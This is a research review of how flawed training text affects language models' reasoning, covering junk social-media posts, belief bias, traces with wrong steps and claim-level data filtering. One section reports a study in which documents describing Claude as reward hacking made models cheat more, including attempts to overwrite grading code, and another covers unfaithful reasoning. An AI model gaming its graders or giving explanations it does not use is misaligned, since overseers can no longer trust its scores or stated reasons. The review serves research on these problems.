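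These experiments concern knowledge of facts and science, and none of them removed documents because of the reasoning they contained. Removing documents on that basis would be harder, since documents with the same bad argument may have few words in common. A keyword search for the story about the uncle would miss the one about the grandmother, and it would find many pages about uncles that contain no argument.

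### Training on junk posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, didn't try to link particular documents to particular answers. They continued training four existing models on posts from X, formerly Twitter, then gave each model a short round of training on instructions and answers. They defined junk in two ways:

- **By engagement:** Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement.
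- **By content:** GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts. Its instructions described junk as including conspiracy theories, unsupported assertions and clickbait, and good posts as accurate and clearly reasoned. Its labels matched human judgements 76% of the time.

Each set of posts had about 1.22 million tokens, which is very small for pretraining. The main reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, and models were told to think step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

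| Model | Before training on posts | Long, unpopular posts | Short, popular posts | Good content | Junk content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 89.7 |

The headline result, a fall from 72.1 to 57.2 as the share of junk rose from 0% to 100%, is for Llama 3 with junk defined by engagement. For the other three models, the difference was between 3.9 and 6.7 points. Most of Llama 3's decline came after the share of junk passed 50%. It scored 71.2 at 20% junk, 69.3 at 50% and 64.1 at 80%.

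The content definition is closer to the problem of unreliable claims and bad reasons, but it had a smaller effect. Llama 3 lost 8.9 points when all the posts had junk content and none when 80% of them did. The dataset doesn't separate false claims from clickbait and boasting, so even this result is weak evidence about the effect of unsound arguments.

Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify the 501 wrong answers that Llama 3 gave after training on short, popular posts. In 74.8% of them the model gave no reasoning, and in about another 12% it didn't make a plan or didn't finish the one it had made. Only 1.6% showed faulty logic, which is probably an underestimate because the classification counted faulty logic only when the model had written a plan. Still, the main effect was on whether the model reasoned at all, and when it gave no reasons it couldn't repeat the toxin story.

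The damage was hard to repair. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, it reasoned more often but made even more mistakes. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model that could also correct facts and logic, worked much better. After six rounds of it, the model skipped steps about as rarely as the original had. Xing and colleagues then tried more training on instructions, using up to 50,000 examples with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but the score was still 17.3 points below the original model's. Further training on clean web text helped less.

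### Short posts and other explanations

Short posts of any quality might teach a model to write short answers. To test this, Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone and by popularity alone. Llama 3 scored 10.0 points lower after training on short posts than on long ones, and 16.6 points lower after training on popular posts than on unpopular ones. When they selected posts by both criteria, the gap was 14.9 points. Length therefore explains some of the decline in reasoning but probably not all of it.

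The type of mistake changed too. The model gave no reasoning in 74.8% of its wrong answers after training on short, popular posts, compared with 29.8% after training on posts selected only for being short. It isn't clear why popularity matters. The short, popular posts were angrier, more negative and more self-referential than the comparison posts, but Xing and colleagues present these only as possible causes. Repetition is an unlikely cause, since the popular posts contained fewer duplicates.

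Another possibility is that any further training of this kind does some harm. Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and with randomly chosen posts. Llama 3's score on ARC-Challenge fell from 77.2 to 66.6 after training on C4 and to 66.8 after training on the random posts. The 10.6-point drop with C4 is more than half of the 20-point drop with junk. With C4 as the baseline instead of the long posts, the junk lowered the score by 9.4 points.

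Extra training on C4 did much less harm than training on junk in a test of finding information in long texts. Llama 3 scored 93.9 before the extra training, 90.3 after C4 and 71.0 after junk. When Xing and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, to a tenth of its usual value, the score after junk was 87.6. They also trained a 70-billion-parameter model on junk, and its score on ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They don't report training this model on better text for comparison, so some or all of that decline might have happened with better text too.

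These results don't contradict *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which large models tolerated a lot of junk. That study mixed the junk with ordinary text from the beginning of training, whereas this experiment added it at the end, and in the worst cases the text added was all junk. The experiment is good evidence that the style of recent training text can affect whether a model reasons step by step, but much weaker evidence that unsound arguments scattered through pretraining data teach a model to argue badly.

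### Believable conclusions from invalid arguments

Even a model that does reason might accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true. Consider the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. The same form of argument would prove that mice are insects, since all insects need oxygen and so do mice. People accept the first argument more readily than the second, a tendency that psychologists call belief bias. The health page also combines a true conclusion with a bad argument.

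In 2022, Dasgupta and colleagues found that large language models had a similar bias. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the finding as human-like "content effects", meaning that the subject of an argument affects how a model judges its logic. Later studies, which *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarises, found the effect in other kinds of logical inference.

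More recent models vary widely. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. They measured bias as

Δ = accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict

The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and was positive in 12 of the 14 models. It was under 2 points in the best models and as high as 46.9 in the weakest.

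The larger gaps may not be due to belief, however. Poddar and colleagues also used arguments with made-up words, like "All blargs are zimons", and counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that called every argument invalid, whatever its content, would therefore get 78% right in the first group and 26% in the second. That 52-point gap is larger than any they found.

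A 2026 competition used a fairer measure. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers compared accuracy on valid and invalid arguments, and on plausible and implausible ones, balancing each comparison for the other property. A model that labelled every argument invalid would still score poorly, but its score wouldn't depend on how many arguments of each kind the test contained.

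The small gaps in the best models are easier to interpret, because a model that judges nearly every argument correctly can't have a large bias of any kind. The strongest models have improved greatly since 2025, so belief bias in formal logic probably now mainly affects weaker ones.

Longer reasoning may also help. *DERELAB* (2026) tested a related bias, whether models cling to an earlier conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 tests but close to zero in one, in which Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering. If reasoning at length reduces such biases, a believable conclusion could more easily mislead a model that has learned to skip its reasoning.

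A model that does well at formal logic may still judge ordinary web pages badly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) distinguishes formal validity from what people would accept in everyday reasoning, and notes that it is unclear whether gains in maths and science carry over to everyday reasoning. The argument about the uncle is weak evidence rather than a failed proof, and a model has to judge how weak it is.

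None of these studies traced belief bias to particular training documents. The bias could come from the many web pages that support true conclusions with invalid arguments. But a model might favour a true conclusion simply because similar sentences appeared many times in its training data, in which case removing the invalid arguments would make little difference. Researchers could test this by retraining a model on data that omits those arguments but keeps their conclusions, much as Nadkarni and colleagues did with facts.

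### Documents that only describe a behaviour

The documents discussed so far mostly show a method or style that a model could copy, but a document may also change what a model does by describing a behaviour without giving an example of it. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in a preliminary 2025 Anthropic study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

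Hu and colleagues generated two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. In one set Claude always exploited flaws in its tasks when it could, and in the other it never did. Both sets discussed this behavior, called reward hacking, in general terms without demonstrating it. The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known problems.

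The largest model in the main series cheated on 4.7% of the tasks before this training. The rate rose to 9.1% after training on documents saying that Claude cheats and fell to 3.5% after training on documents saying that it doesn't. The model's written reasoning also changed. The share of responses in which it reasoned about maximising its reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the first set of documents. It rose to 2.2% after the second set, possibly because some of those documents said that doing what the user wants is the best way to maximise reward.

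The pattern didn't hold for every model. Training on documents that describe Claude as cheating didn't make one of the smaller models cheat more, and Hu and colleagues can't explain why. Another model didn't cheat less after training on documents that describe Claude as not cheating. The definition of cheating was also loose in places. For one task it included using pretentious language, which an honest model might do too.

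More realistic training afterwards removed most of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's answers. Some milder effects remained in a much weaker form. The experiment also used far more text on one subject than a model is normally trained on at once. One set had 92 million tokens and the other had 150 million, all placed at the end of pretraining.

Everyday reasoning might be affected similarly. Pages saying that AI models fall for anecdotes might make a model slightly more likely to do so, even if the pages contain no anecdotes. But Hu and colleagues' documents described how a named AI model behaves, and the models they trained may have treated this as information about themselves. A model is much less likely to treat a page about how people justify exercise that way.

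## What do models learn from right answers reached by wrong steps?

Models can learn to give right answers from training text whose steps are wrong, but they tend to write wrong steps themselves. In experiments with mazes, arithmetic and reading questions, training on wrong steps often made answers only slightly less accurate, especially when a model could find the answer without the steps. These experiments are the closest so far to training on true claims with bogus justifications. They suggest that a model trained on many pages like the health page could correctly say that exercise protects the heart but still explain it with the toxin story.

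### Answers, steps and style

Suppose a student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one maths course. There are nine possible programmes: three with both maths courses, three with only algebra and three with only geometry. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) shows two solutions by the same language model. The first counts the three programmes with both maths courses, then counts the same three twice more under other descriptions, and gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The second uses the right cases but counts six programmes instead of three in two of them, and gets 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. A filter that checked only final answers would keep the first solution and drop the second, although the second has the better method.

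Researchers call written steps like these a reasoning trace. Answer accuracy measures whether the final answer is right, and step validity measures whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Style is the wording, length and layout of the trace, whether or not its steps are right.

Most tests of reasoning measure only answer accuracy, which can be a poor guide to whether the steps are right. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with right answers from Gemma 2 27B and judged the reasoning in four of them to be wrong. They found only minor problems in six of ten solutions with wrong answers. The samples are tiny, but the results for a second model were similar, with wrong reasoning in two of the solutions with right answers and only minor problems in seven of those with wrong answers.

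### Right answers with the wrong facts

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran the experiment most like the health page in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. They fine-tuned small pretrained models to answer questions about short passages. Each training example had a two-step trace, with the type of question and then the fact needed to answer it, followed by the answer. Both steps were right in one version of the data and wrong in the other, but the answer was always right.

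One test passage lists a man's jobs, and the model has to say where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. After training on wrong traces, a small Llama model cited an irrelevant fact, his job at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959, and then gave the correct answer.

The table shows the percentage of right answers after three kinds of training, and how often the models named the right type of question in their traces.

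| Model and test | Answers: no traces | Answers: right traces | Answers: wrong traces | Question type: right traces | Question type: wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, overlapping events | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 47.1 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, overlapping events | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 39.1 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, web search questions | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 60.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, web search questions | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | 59.9 | 20.0 |
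| Qwen3 1.7B, short stories | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 60.6 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, short stories | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 61.7 | 3.5 |

Models trained on wrong traces sometimes answered more accurately than models trained on right traces and sometimes less accurately, but they were always much worse at naming the type of question. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the form of the traces and ignored their meaning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model behaved similarly on the first test. It answered 82.0% of questions correctly after training on right traces and 79.3% after training on wrong ones, but it named the question type correctly 60.0% of the time after training on right traces and only 21.6% after training on wrong ones.

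In most cases the models did about as well without any traces, which helps explain why wrong steps had little effect on their answers. Traces clearly helped in only one case, Qwen on the web search questions, and there the right traces helped more than the wrong ones.

The results for the second step are also odd, because models trained on wrong facts still picked out the right fact 56.9% and 73.6% of the time on the questions about overlapping events. Bhambri and colleagues don't explain why, so the drop in accuracy on question type is the clearer evidence that the models copied the errors.

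### Traces from the wrong maze

Pretrained models may already know how to answer a question before anyone fine-tunes them. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters, and each learned from 500,000 mazes. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, which gives each cell n that it might explore a score:

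f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start, and h(n) is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance. The algorithm keeps exploring the cell with the lowest score until it reaches the goal. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the cell (1, 4) is one step from the start and at least two from the goal, so its score is 3. The trace records each cell when the algorithm adds it to its list and again when the algorithm has finished with it. A program can therefore replay a trace and reject it if, for example, it enters a wall or leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

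For the corrupted version, Valmeekam and colleagues gave each maze the trace from a different maze and left the correct path in place. The table shows the percentage of test mazes the models solved.

| Traces in the training text | Trained and tested on mazes without loops | Trained and tested on mazes with random walls | Trained on random walls, tested on cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
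| From the same maze | 79.9 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| From another maze | 83.3 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on mismatched traces solved more mazes than the models trained on matching traces, but they never wrote a valid trace. When the models trained on matching traces found a correct path, their traces were valid 97.7%, 81.1% and 85.2% of the time in the three tests.

Nobody knows exactly why irrelevant traces help so much. One possible explanation is that writing extra tokens gives a model more computation before it answers. Earlier studies found that even meaningless filler can improve answers on some tasks. A second is that a model that has learned to ignore its trace may avoid being misled by errors in it. This second explanation is only a guess, but it would fit the large advantage of irrelevant traces on mazes with random walls, where the matching traces were less often valid.

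Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share, then recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Web text contains both sound and unsound reasons for the same claims, so it probably resembles the mixed training sets more than either unmixed one.

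The researchers also trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, in this case for solving the maze. The model trained on random walls and matching traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes of the same kind, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on mazes without loops, validity stayed at about 97% to 98%. Rewarding answers can therefore make the written steps worse, though it doesn't always.

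### Arithmetic with checkable steps

Mazes have little in common with written arguments. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses word problems, which are a little closer. A program generates the problems, so the quantities each step should use are known. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts.

In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine). A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, or 21, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh, also 21. The question is how many organs there are in the marsh. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which is 16 modulo 23, and 21 × 16 = 336, which is 14 modulo 23.

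Suppose a trace adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea. It still gets 21 + 18, and every later number is right. But the step makes no sense, since manatees aren't organs. The checker compares the quantities a step uses as well as their values, so it rejects the step.

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. For some models, they corrupted the training data by replacing each problem's trace with one from another problem. For others, they shuffled all the tokens in the first part of each trace into one unreadable block. The table shows the percentage of right answers. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

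| Traces in the training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Only the models trained on valid traces wrote a trace that passed the checker. Light shuffling did not reduce accuracy, even though "10% of sentences" came to 21% of the tokens because the shuffled block always ended at the end of a sentence.

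The shuffled block is still useful because it contains the names and values that later steps need. In one example, a model trained with 30% shuffling wrote a garbled block, then correctly took the values 13 and 22 from it for its later steps. An invalid trace can therefore contain useful working that is hard to read. The toxin story is easy to read but contains no useful working, so we can infer little about it from the shuffling result.

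Traces from other problems are a better comparison. In one test problem, a "newt nook" has 13 gila monsters and 4 more skinks than gila monsters. That makes 13 + 17 = 30 animals, which is 7 modulo 23. The model's trace defined three quantities about canned peas and canned broth, all equal to 0, and then gave the answer 7.

This worked only on short problems. Models trained on such traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 66.4% of those with eight and 19.9% of those with 15. The model trained without traces did better, solving 84.6% of the problems with eight operations, so irrelevant steps did some harm here, although they helped a great deal in the mazes. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the harder problems need more sequential calculation than a model can do without writing it down, while the unfamiliar mazes differed only in their layout, on a grid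 of the same size.

They also tested whether models copy style when every step is valid, by training a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, including those the question didn't need. On problems with 15 operations, only 40.2% of this model's traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces. About 38% of the problems had no unnecessary quantities to calculate, so the model added unnecessary steps to nearly all the problems that allowed them.

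### Invalid steps after valid training

Even the model trained only on valid traces sometimes reached a right answer through invalid steps. The steps were invalid in 0.5% of its right answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. Doubling the training length made little difference.

On the hardest problems, 750 right answers had invalid traces. Of these traces, 366 were malformed, usually because they used an undefined symbol. The other 384 were well formed and had correct arithmetic, but nearly all used the wrong quantity in some step. In 234 cases the mistake didn't change the value of the step, often because two quantities happened to be equal, as in the manatee example. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

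Wrong steps are especially likely to lead to a right answer in this task, because there are only 23 possible values and multiplying by zero gives zero even when the other number is wrong. The 31.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often right answers come from wrong steps in other tasks. The trend is more informative, because it shows that a model can write valid steps on familiar problems and invalid ones on harder problems of the same kind. Valmeekam and colleagues found the same trend in mazes, where the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 87.9% at familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest mazes.

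A bad reason in a model's output is weak evidence that the model learned it from a bad page. Removing every unsound justification from the training text wouldn't stop a model from producing new ones on unfamiliar questions.

### When a model ignores its own steps

It may seem strange that a model would write one thing and answer another. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how this can develop, using very small transformers and problems with a single intermediate step:

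a × b − c → d − c → answer

The arithmetic is modulo 97. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, and the answer is −1, which counts as 96. In some training examples, Wang and colleagues replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the answer 96. In others, they changed a number in the question.

A model can work out the answer from the written step in one operation, or from the question in two. To find out which the model was using, Wang and colleagues replaced its written step with a random number and checked whether its answer changed.

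When 10% of the written steps were wrong but only 1% of the questions were, the model first learned to follow the step. Later, when the question and the step implied different answers, it spread its probability almost evenly over all the possible answers. In the end it calculated the answer from the question and ignored the step. With the two error rates reversed, the model went on following the step. With errors in 10% of both, it stayed at the second stage.

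The models didn't always stop using the steps as soon as the steps became slightly less reliable than the question. They seemed biased toward the simpler calculation, and when Wang and colleagues made the question harder to solve directly, they kept using the steps even when more of them were wrong. Longer training generally made the models more likely to ignore the steps.

After training on junk posts, a model often left out its reasoning, but here the model still writes the step and doesn't use it. If something similar happens with web text, a model trained on many bogus explanations of true claims might learn to state the claims from memory and add explanations it doesn't use. The model would then still be fairly reliable on the true claims, but its explanations would be a poor guide to why it gave its answer.

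### Traces with wrong answers

Training on traces with wrong answers can also improve a model. Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned small base models on three kinds of solutions: correct ones written by people, Gemma 2 27B solutions with right answers, and Gemma 2 27B solutions with wrong answers. The table shows the highest percentage each fine-tuned model scored on the test questions at any point in training.

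| Model and test | Written by people | By Gemma, right answers | By Gemma, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, competition maths | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, school maths | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma 2 2B, programming | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, competition maths | 56 | 52 | 53 |

The gains in school maths are large. The two-point gain in competition maths is about ten of 500 questions, which could easily be chance. The Qwen model, which was already good at maths, did best when trained on the solutions written by people. Right answers mattered more in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target, as in (86 − 50) + 63 − 42 = 57. Gemma 2 2B scored 36% on Countdown after training on solutions that reached the target and 16% after training on solutions that missed it.

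Chandra and colleagues offer two reasons why wrong answers can help. First, many of the steps are sound, as in the second solution to the course problem, where only the counting went wrong. Second, text by a related model is closer to what the small model would write itself, so it is easier to learn from. At the start of training, Gemma 2 2B had a loss of 0.86 on the solutions written by people, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 on the two sets written by the larger model.

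To test the second reason, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. This raised the score in competition maths from 17% to 20% for Gemma 2 2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma 2 9B. In the example they print, though, the paraphrase also adds a standard closing line stating the final answer, so some of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer.

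A further experiment separates the effect of style from that of sound steps quite well. Chandra and colleagues asked the larger model for completely flawed solutions. One problem was to find how many lemons 4 gallons of lemonade need if 32 gallons need 24. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, divides by a cube root and gets 9.26 lemons instead of 3. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on a mix of these flawed solutions and ones with right answers.

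| Share of completely flawed solutions | Score in competition maths | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |

The model could predict the flawed solutions as easily as the good ones, but training on them made it much worse at maths. Trained on flawed solutions alone, it scored below the 12% it got before any fine-tuning. A familiar style therefore can't make up for steps that are all wrong. Chandra and colleagues describe the result with 25% flawed solutions as tolerance of moderate errors, since the score was still slightly above the 17% from training on solutions written by people. The 25% mix also scored five points lower than training without flawed solutions.

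In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained large models on traces from smaller, weaker "teacher" models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The table shows the larger models' average scores on five tests, four of them in maths.

| Larger model | Before training | Wrong-answer traces only | All traces | Right-answer traces only |
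|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 30.71 | 43.77 | 45.57 | 50.76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.91 | 50.28 | 50.02 | 53.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38.92 | 55.94 | 58.73 | 59.83 |

Traces with wrong answers produced between 65% and 83% of the improvement that traces with right answers did. The comparison is imperfect because each teacher attempted each problem only once, so the wrong-answer traces came from problems the teacher had failed, which were probably harder.

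Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the structure of the traces. In one test, the 7B model scored 71.2% on competition maths with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had learned to reason at length, and 67.2% with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had not. In one case they describe, a trained model's solution was 984 tokens long, compared with 307 before training, and it avoided the teacher's numerical errors.

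These two studies used text with false conclusions and many sound reasons, the reverse of the health page. They also measured the fine-tuned models by their final answers, so higher scores show that the models learned something useful from flawed text, but not whether they also learned its bad steps.

### From traces to arguments on web pages

Models trained on web text will probably also learn to copy invalid steps, because the next-token loss does not depend on whether a step is valid. Whether they will still reach the right answers is less certain, because that depends much more on the task. Answers were most reliable when a model could do without the steps, as with the short arithmetic problems, and least reliable when the problems were long.

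"Exercise protects the heart" is like a short problem in this respect, because a model can learn it from thousands of pages and repeat it without any reasoning. Many pages also state the claim before the reason, whereas the traces in these experiments came before the answers. On such pages, the reason isn't yet in the context when the model predicts the claim, so it can't directly affect that prediction.

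But people also ask why exercise protects the heart. A model that answers with the toxin story is wrong, even though it is right that exercise protects the heart. A benchmark that tests only whether exercise protects the heart would miss this error.

The toxin story is also a different kind of error, because it is on topic and sounds plausible, while a trace about canned peas is obviously irrelevant to a question about newts. None of the trace experiments paired right answers with one popular false explanation, repeated in similar words across many examples. When correct solutions and solutions following a consistent false rule were equally common, models did not favour the correct ones, so a popular false explanation might be easier to learn than the random or mismatched steps in these studies.

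It would also be harder to detect. Programs could check every step in the mazes and the arithmetic because the researchers had built the problems themselves, but no program can do this for ordinary arguments.

Most of the models were small, and several studies used fine-tuning, in which a model already knows many of the relevant facts. In pretraining, a model learns the facts and the bad reasons together. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model on mazes, which is some evidence that the findings don't depend on training from scratch. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to the most advanced models.

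A bad explanation could do the most harm when a model uses it to answer a new question. Two models could both correctly say that exercise protects the heart, but disagree about whether swimming in cool water protects it as well as running does. A model that relied on the toxin explanation might expect less benefit from swimming, because swimmers in cool water sweat less, while one that relied on the effect of exercise on blood pressure would have no reason to expect this difference.

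## Can data be cleaned claim by claim?

Researchers can already remove single lines, tokens or claims from training text and keep the rest of the page, and in several experiments this worked better than dropping whole pages. But most of these methods target clutter or a chosen subject, and none was designed to remove a bad reason for a true claim. The methods that judge truth rely on a model's existing knowledge or on a reference text, which is sometimes the page itself, so they can miss popular errors. By a rough estimate, checking every claim in a trillion tokens would take about 2 million GPU-hours. The largest developers could probably supply that much computing time, but they would still need a reliable way to decide which claims and reasons are bad.

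### Removing lines and keeping the page

The pipelines for C4 and RefinedWeb already included some rules that applied to parts of pages. RefinedWeb's developers found many documents "interlaced with undesirable lines" even after software had extracted the main text. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) explain in *FinerWeb-10BT* that typical line rules delete a line if it mentions "javascript", contains only numbers or is too short. Such rules are crude, and the one about "javascript" also deletes good lines from programming tutorials.

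Henriksson and colleagues instead had GPT-4o mini read 20,000 FineWeb pages, up to 15 consecutive lines at a time, and either mark each line as clean or describe what was wrong with it. The model produced 547 descriptions. After discarding rare and mistaken ones, the researchers grouped the rest into eight categories, which covered 14% of the lines. The largest were formatting, style and errors (4.0% of all lines), bibliographic references (2.7%) and promotion and spam (2.2%). No category covered false statements, and the "errors" were mostly in grammar and layout.

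They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb. The classifier scores each line separately, so it can't compare a reason with a claim on another line. One of its highest-scoring lines was about liking the look of a shirt, and one of the lowest contained a patent number. "Sweat flushes toxins from the blood" would probably score well because it is an ordinary sentence. If the health page also cited a study on blood pressure, the classifier might remove the citation, because references count as low quality, and keep the page's anecdotes.

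Small models trained on the cleaned text needed 32% fewer training steps to match the best HellaSwag score of models trained on the original text. In HellaSwag, a model picks a sensible ending for a short passage. The reduction was similar whether the filter removed 8% or 25% of the data. However, the final accuracy was about 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the researchers didn't compare their filter with removing lines at random.

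*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) tested line removal with fixed rules in a full pipeline. The table shows how much text was left after filtering and removing duplicates, and how well models with 530 million parameters performed after training on equal amounts of that text.

| Filters | Tokens left | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Web address and language only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
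| Standard filters for whole pages | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| More page filters, plus line removal | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| FLUX | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

FLUX kept 16% more text than the standard page filters, largely because it deleted lines containing certain words instead of rejecting the whole page. The full pipeline kept 50 billion tokens from one crawl, compared with 40 billion for DCLM's, but a new classifier that favours pages resembling benchmark questions also contributed to that gap.

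FLUX deletes only boilerplate lines, so both bad reasons on the health page would stay. Even a rule that removed exactly the bad reasons wouldn't work well in this pipeline, which drops a whole page if cleaning removes more than 5% of its tokens. The two bad reasons make up 25% of the health page, so the six sound statements would be lost too unless the developers relaxed the limit.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

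A single line can contain both a true claim and a bad reason for it. Rathi and Radford used a method that can separate the two, because it gives each token its own weight:

L = −Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | x_<t)

The weight m_t is 0 for a token that a classifier has flagged and 1 for any other token. Flagged tokens add nothing to the loss, so the model doesn't learn to predict them, but it still uses them as context for later tokens. A stricter version replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model can't use the original token as context either.

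If a classifier flagged only the two bad reasons on the health page, the loss would keep 90 of its 120 terms, all from sound statements. Masking alone works best when the reason follows the claim. If the bad reason about toxins comes first, the model still learns to predict a true conclusion after a false premise. Replacing the reason with a placeholder would prevent this but leave a gap in the text.

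Rathi and Radford wanted to limit a model's knowledge of medicine while preserving its knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used language models to describe the features and identify the medical ones, and kept 600. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the training data.

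Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With placeholders in place of medical tokens, it predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. Dropping whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the compute. In tests on a smaller model, token filtering also did less harm to biology for the same reduction in medical ability. Medical text is spread thinly across the web, which helps explain the difference. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and only half the tokens were medical in the documents that a document-level classifier flagged.

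The token classifiers also worked well with rough labels. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its sentence or document, the resulting classifiers were only slightly worse. They also had a very small classifier label the training data for a larger one. The larger classifier outperformed the small one with token labels but did worse than the small one with document labels. They don't establish why, but one likely reason is that a document supplies hundreds of token examples and only one document example, so mistakes in the token labels can average out. For example, "table" appears in many medical and non-medical documents, while "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones.

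### If the target were falsehood

This averaging works because medicine has its own vocabulary, which falsehood lacks. "Sweat flushes toxins from the blood" and "the kidneys flush toxins from the blood" are almost identical, and no single word in the first is false. A classifier trained on rough labels such as "unreliable page" might learn to flag "toxins", because the word is common on dubious pages, and would then mask accurate text about the kidneys.

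A medical filter can also treat every mention of a drug the same way, but a falsehood filter would have to keep sentences that mention the toxin story only to correct it.

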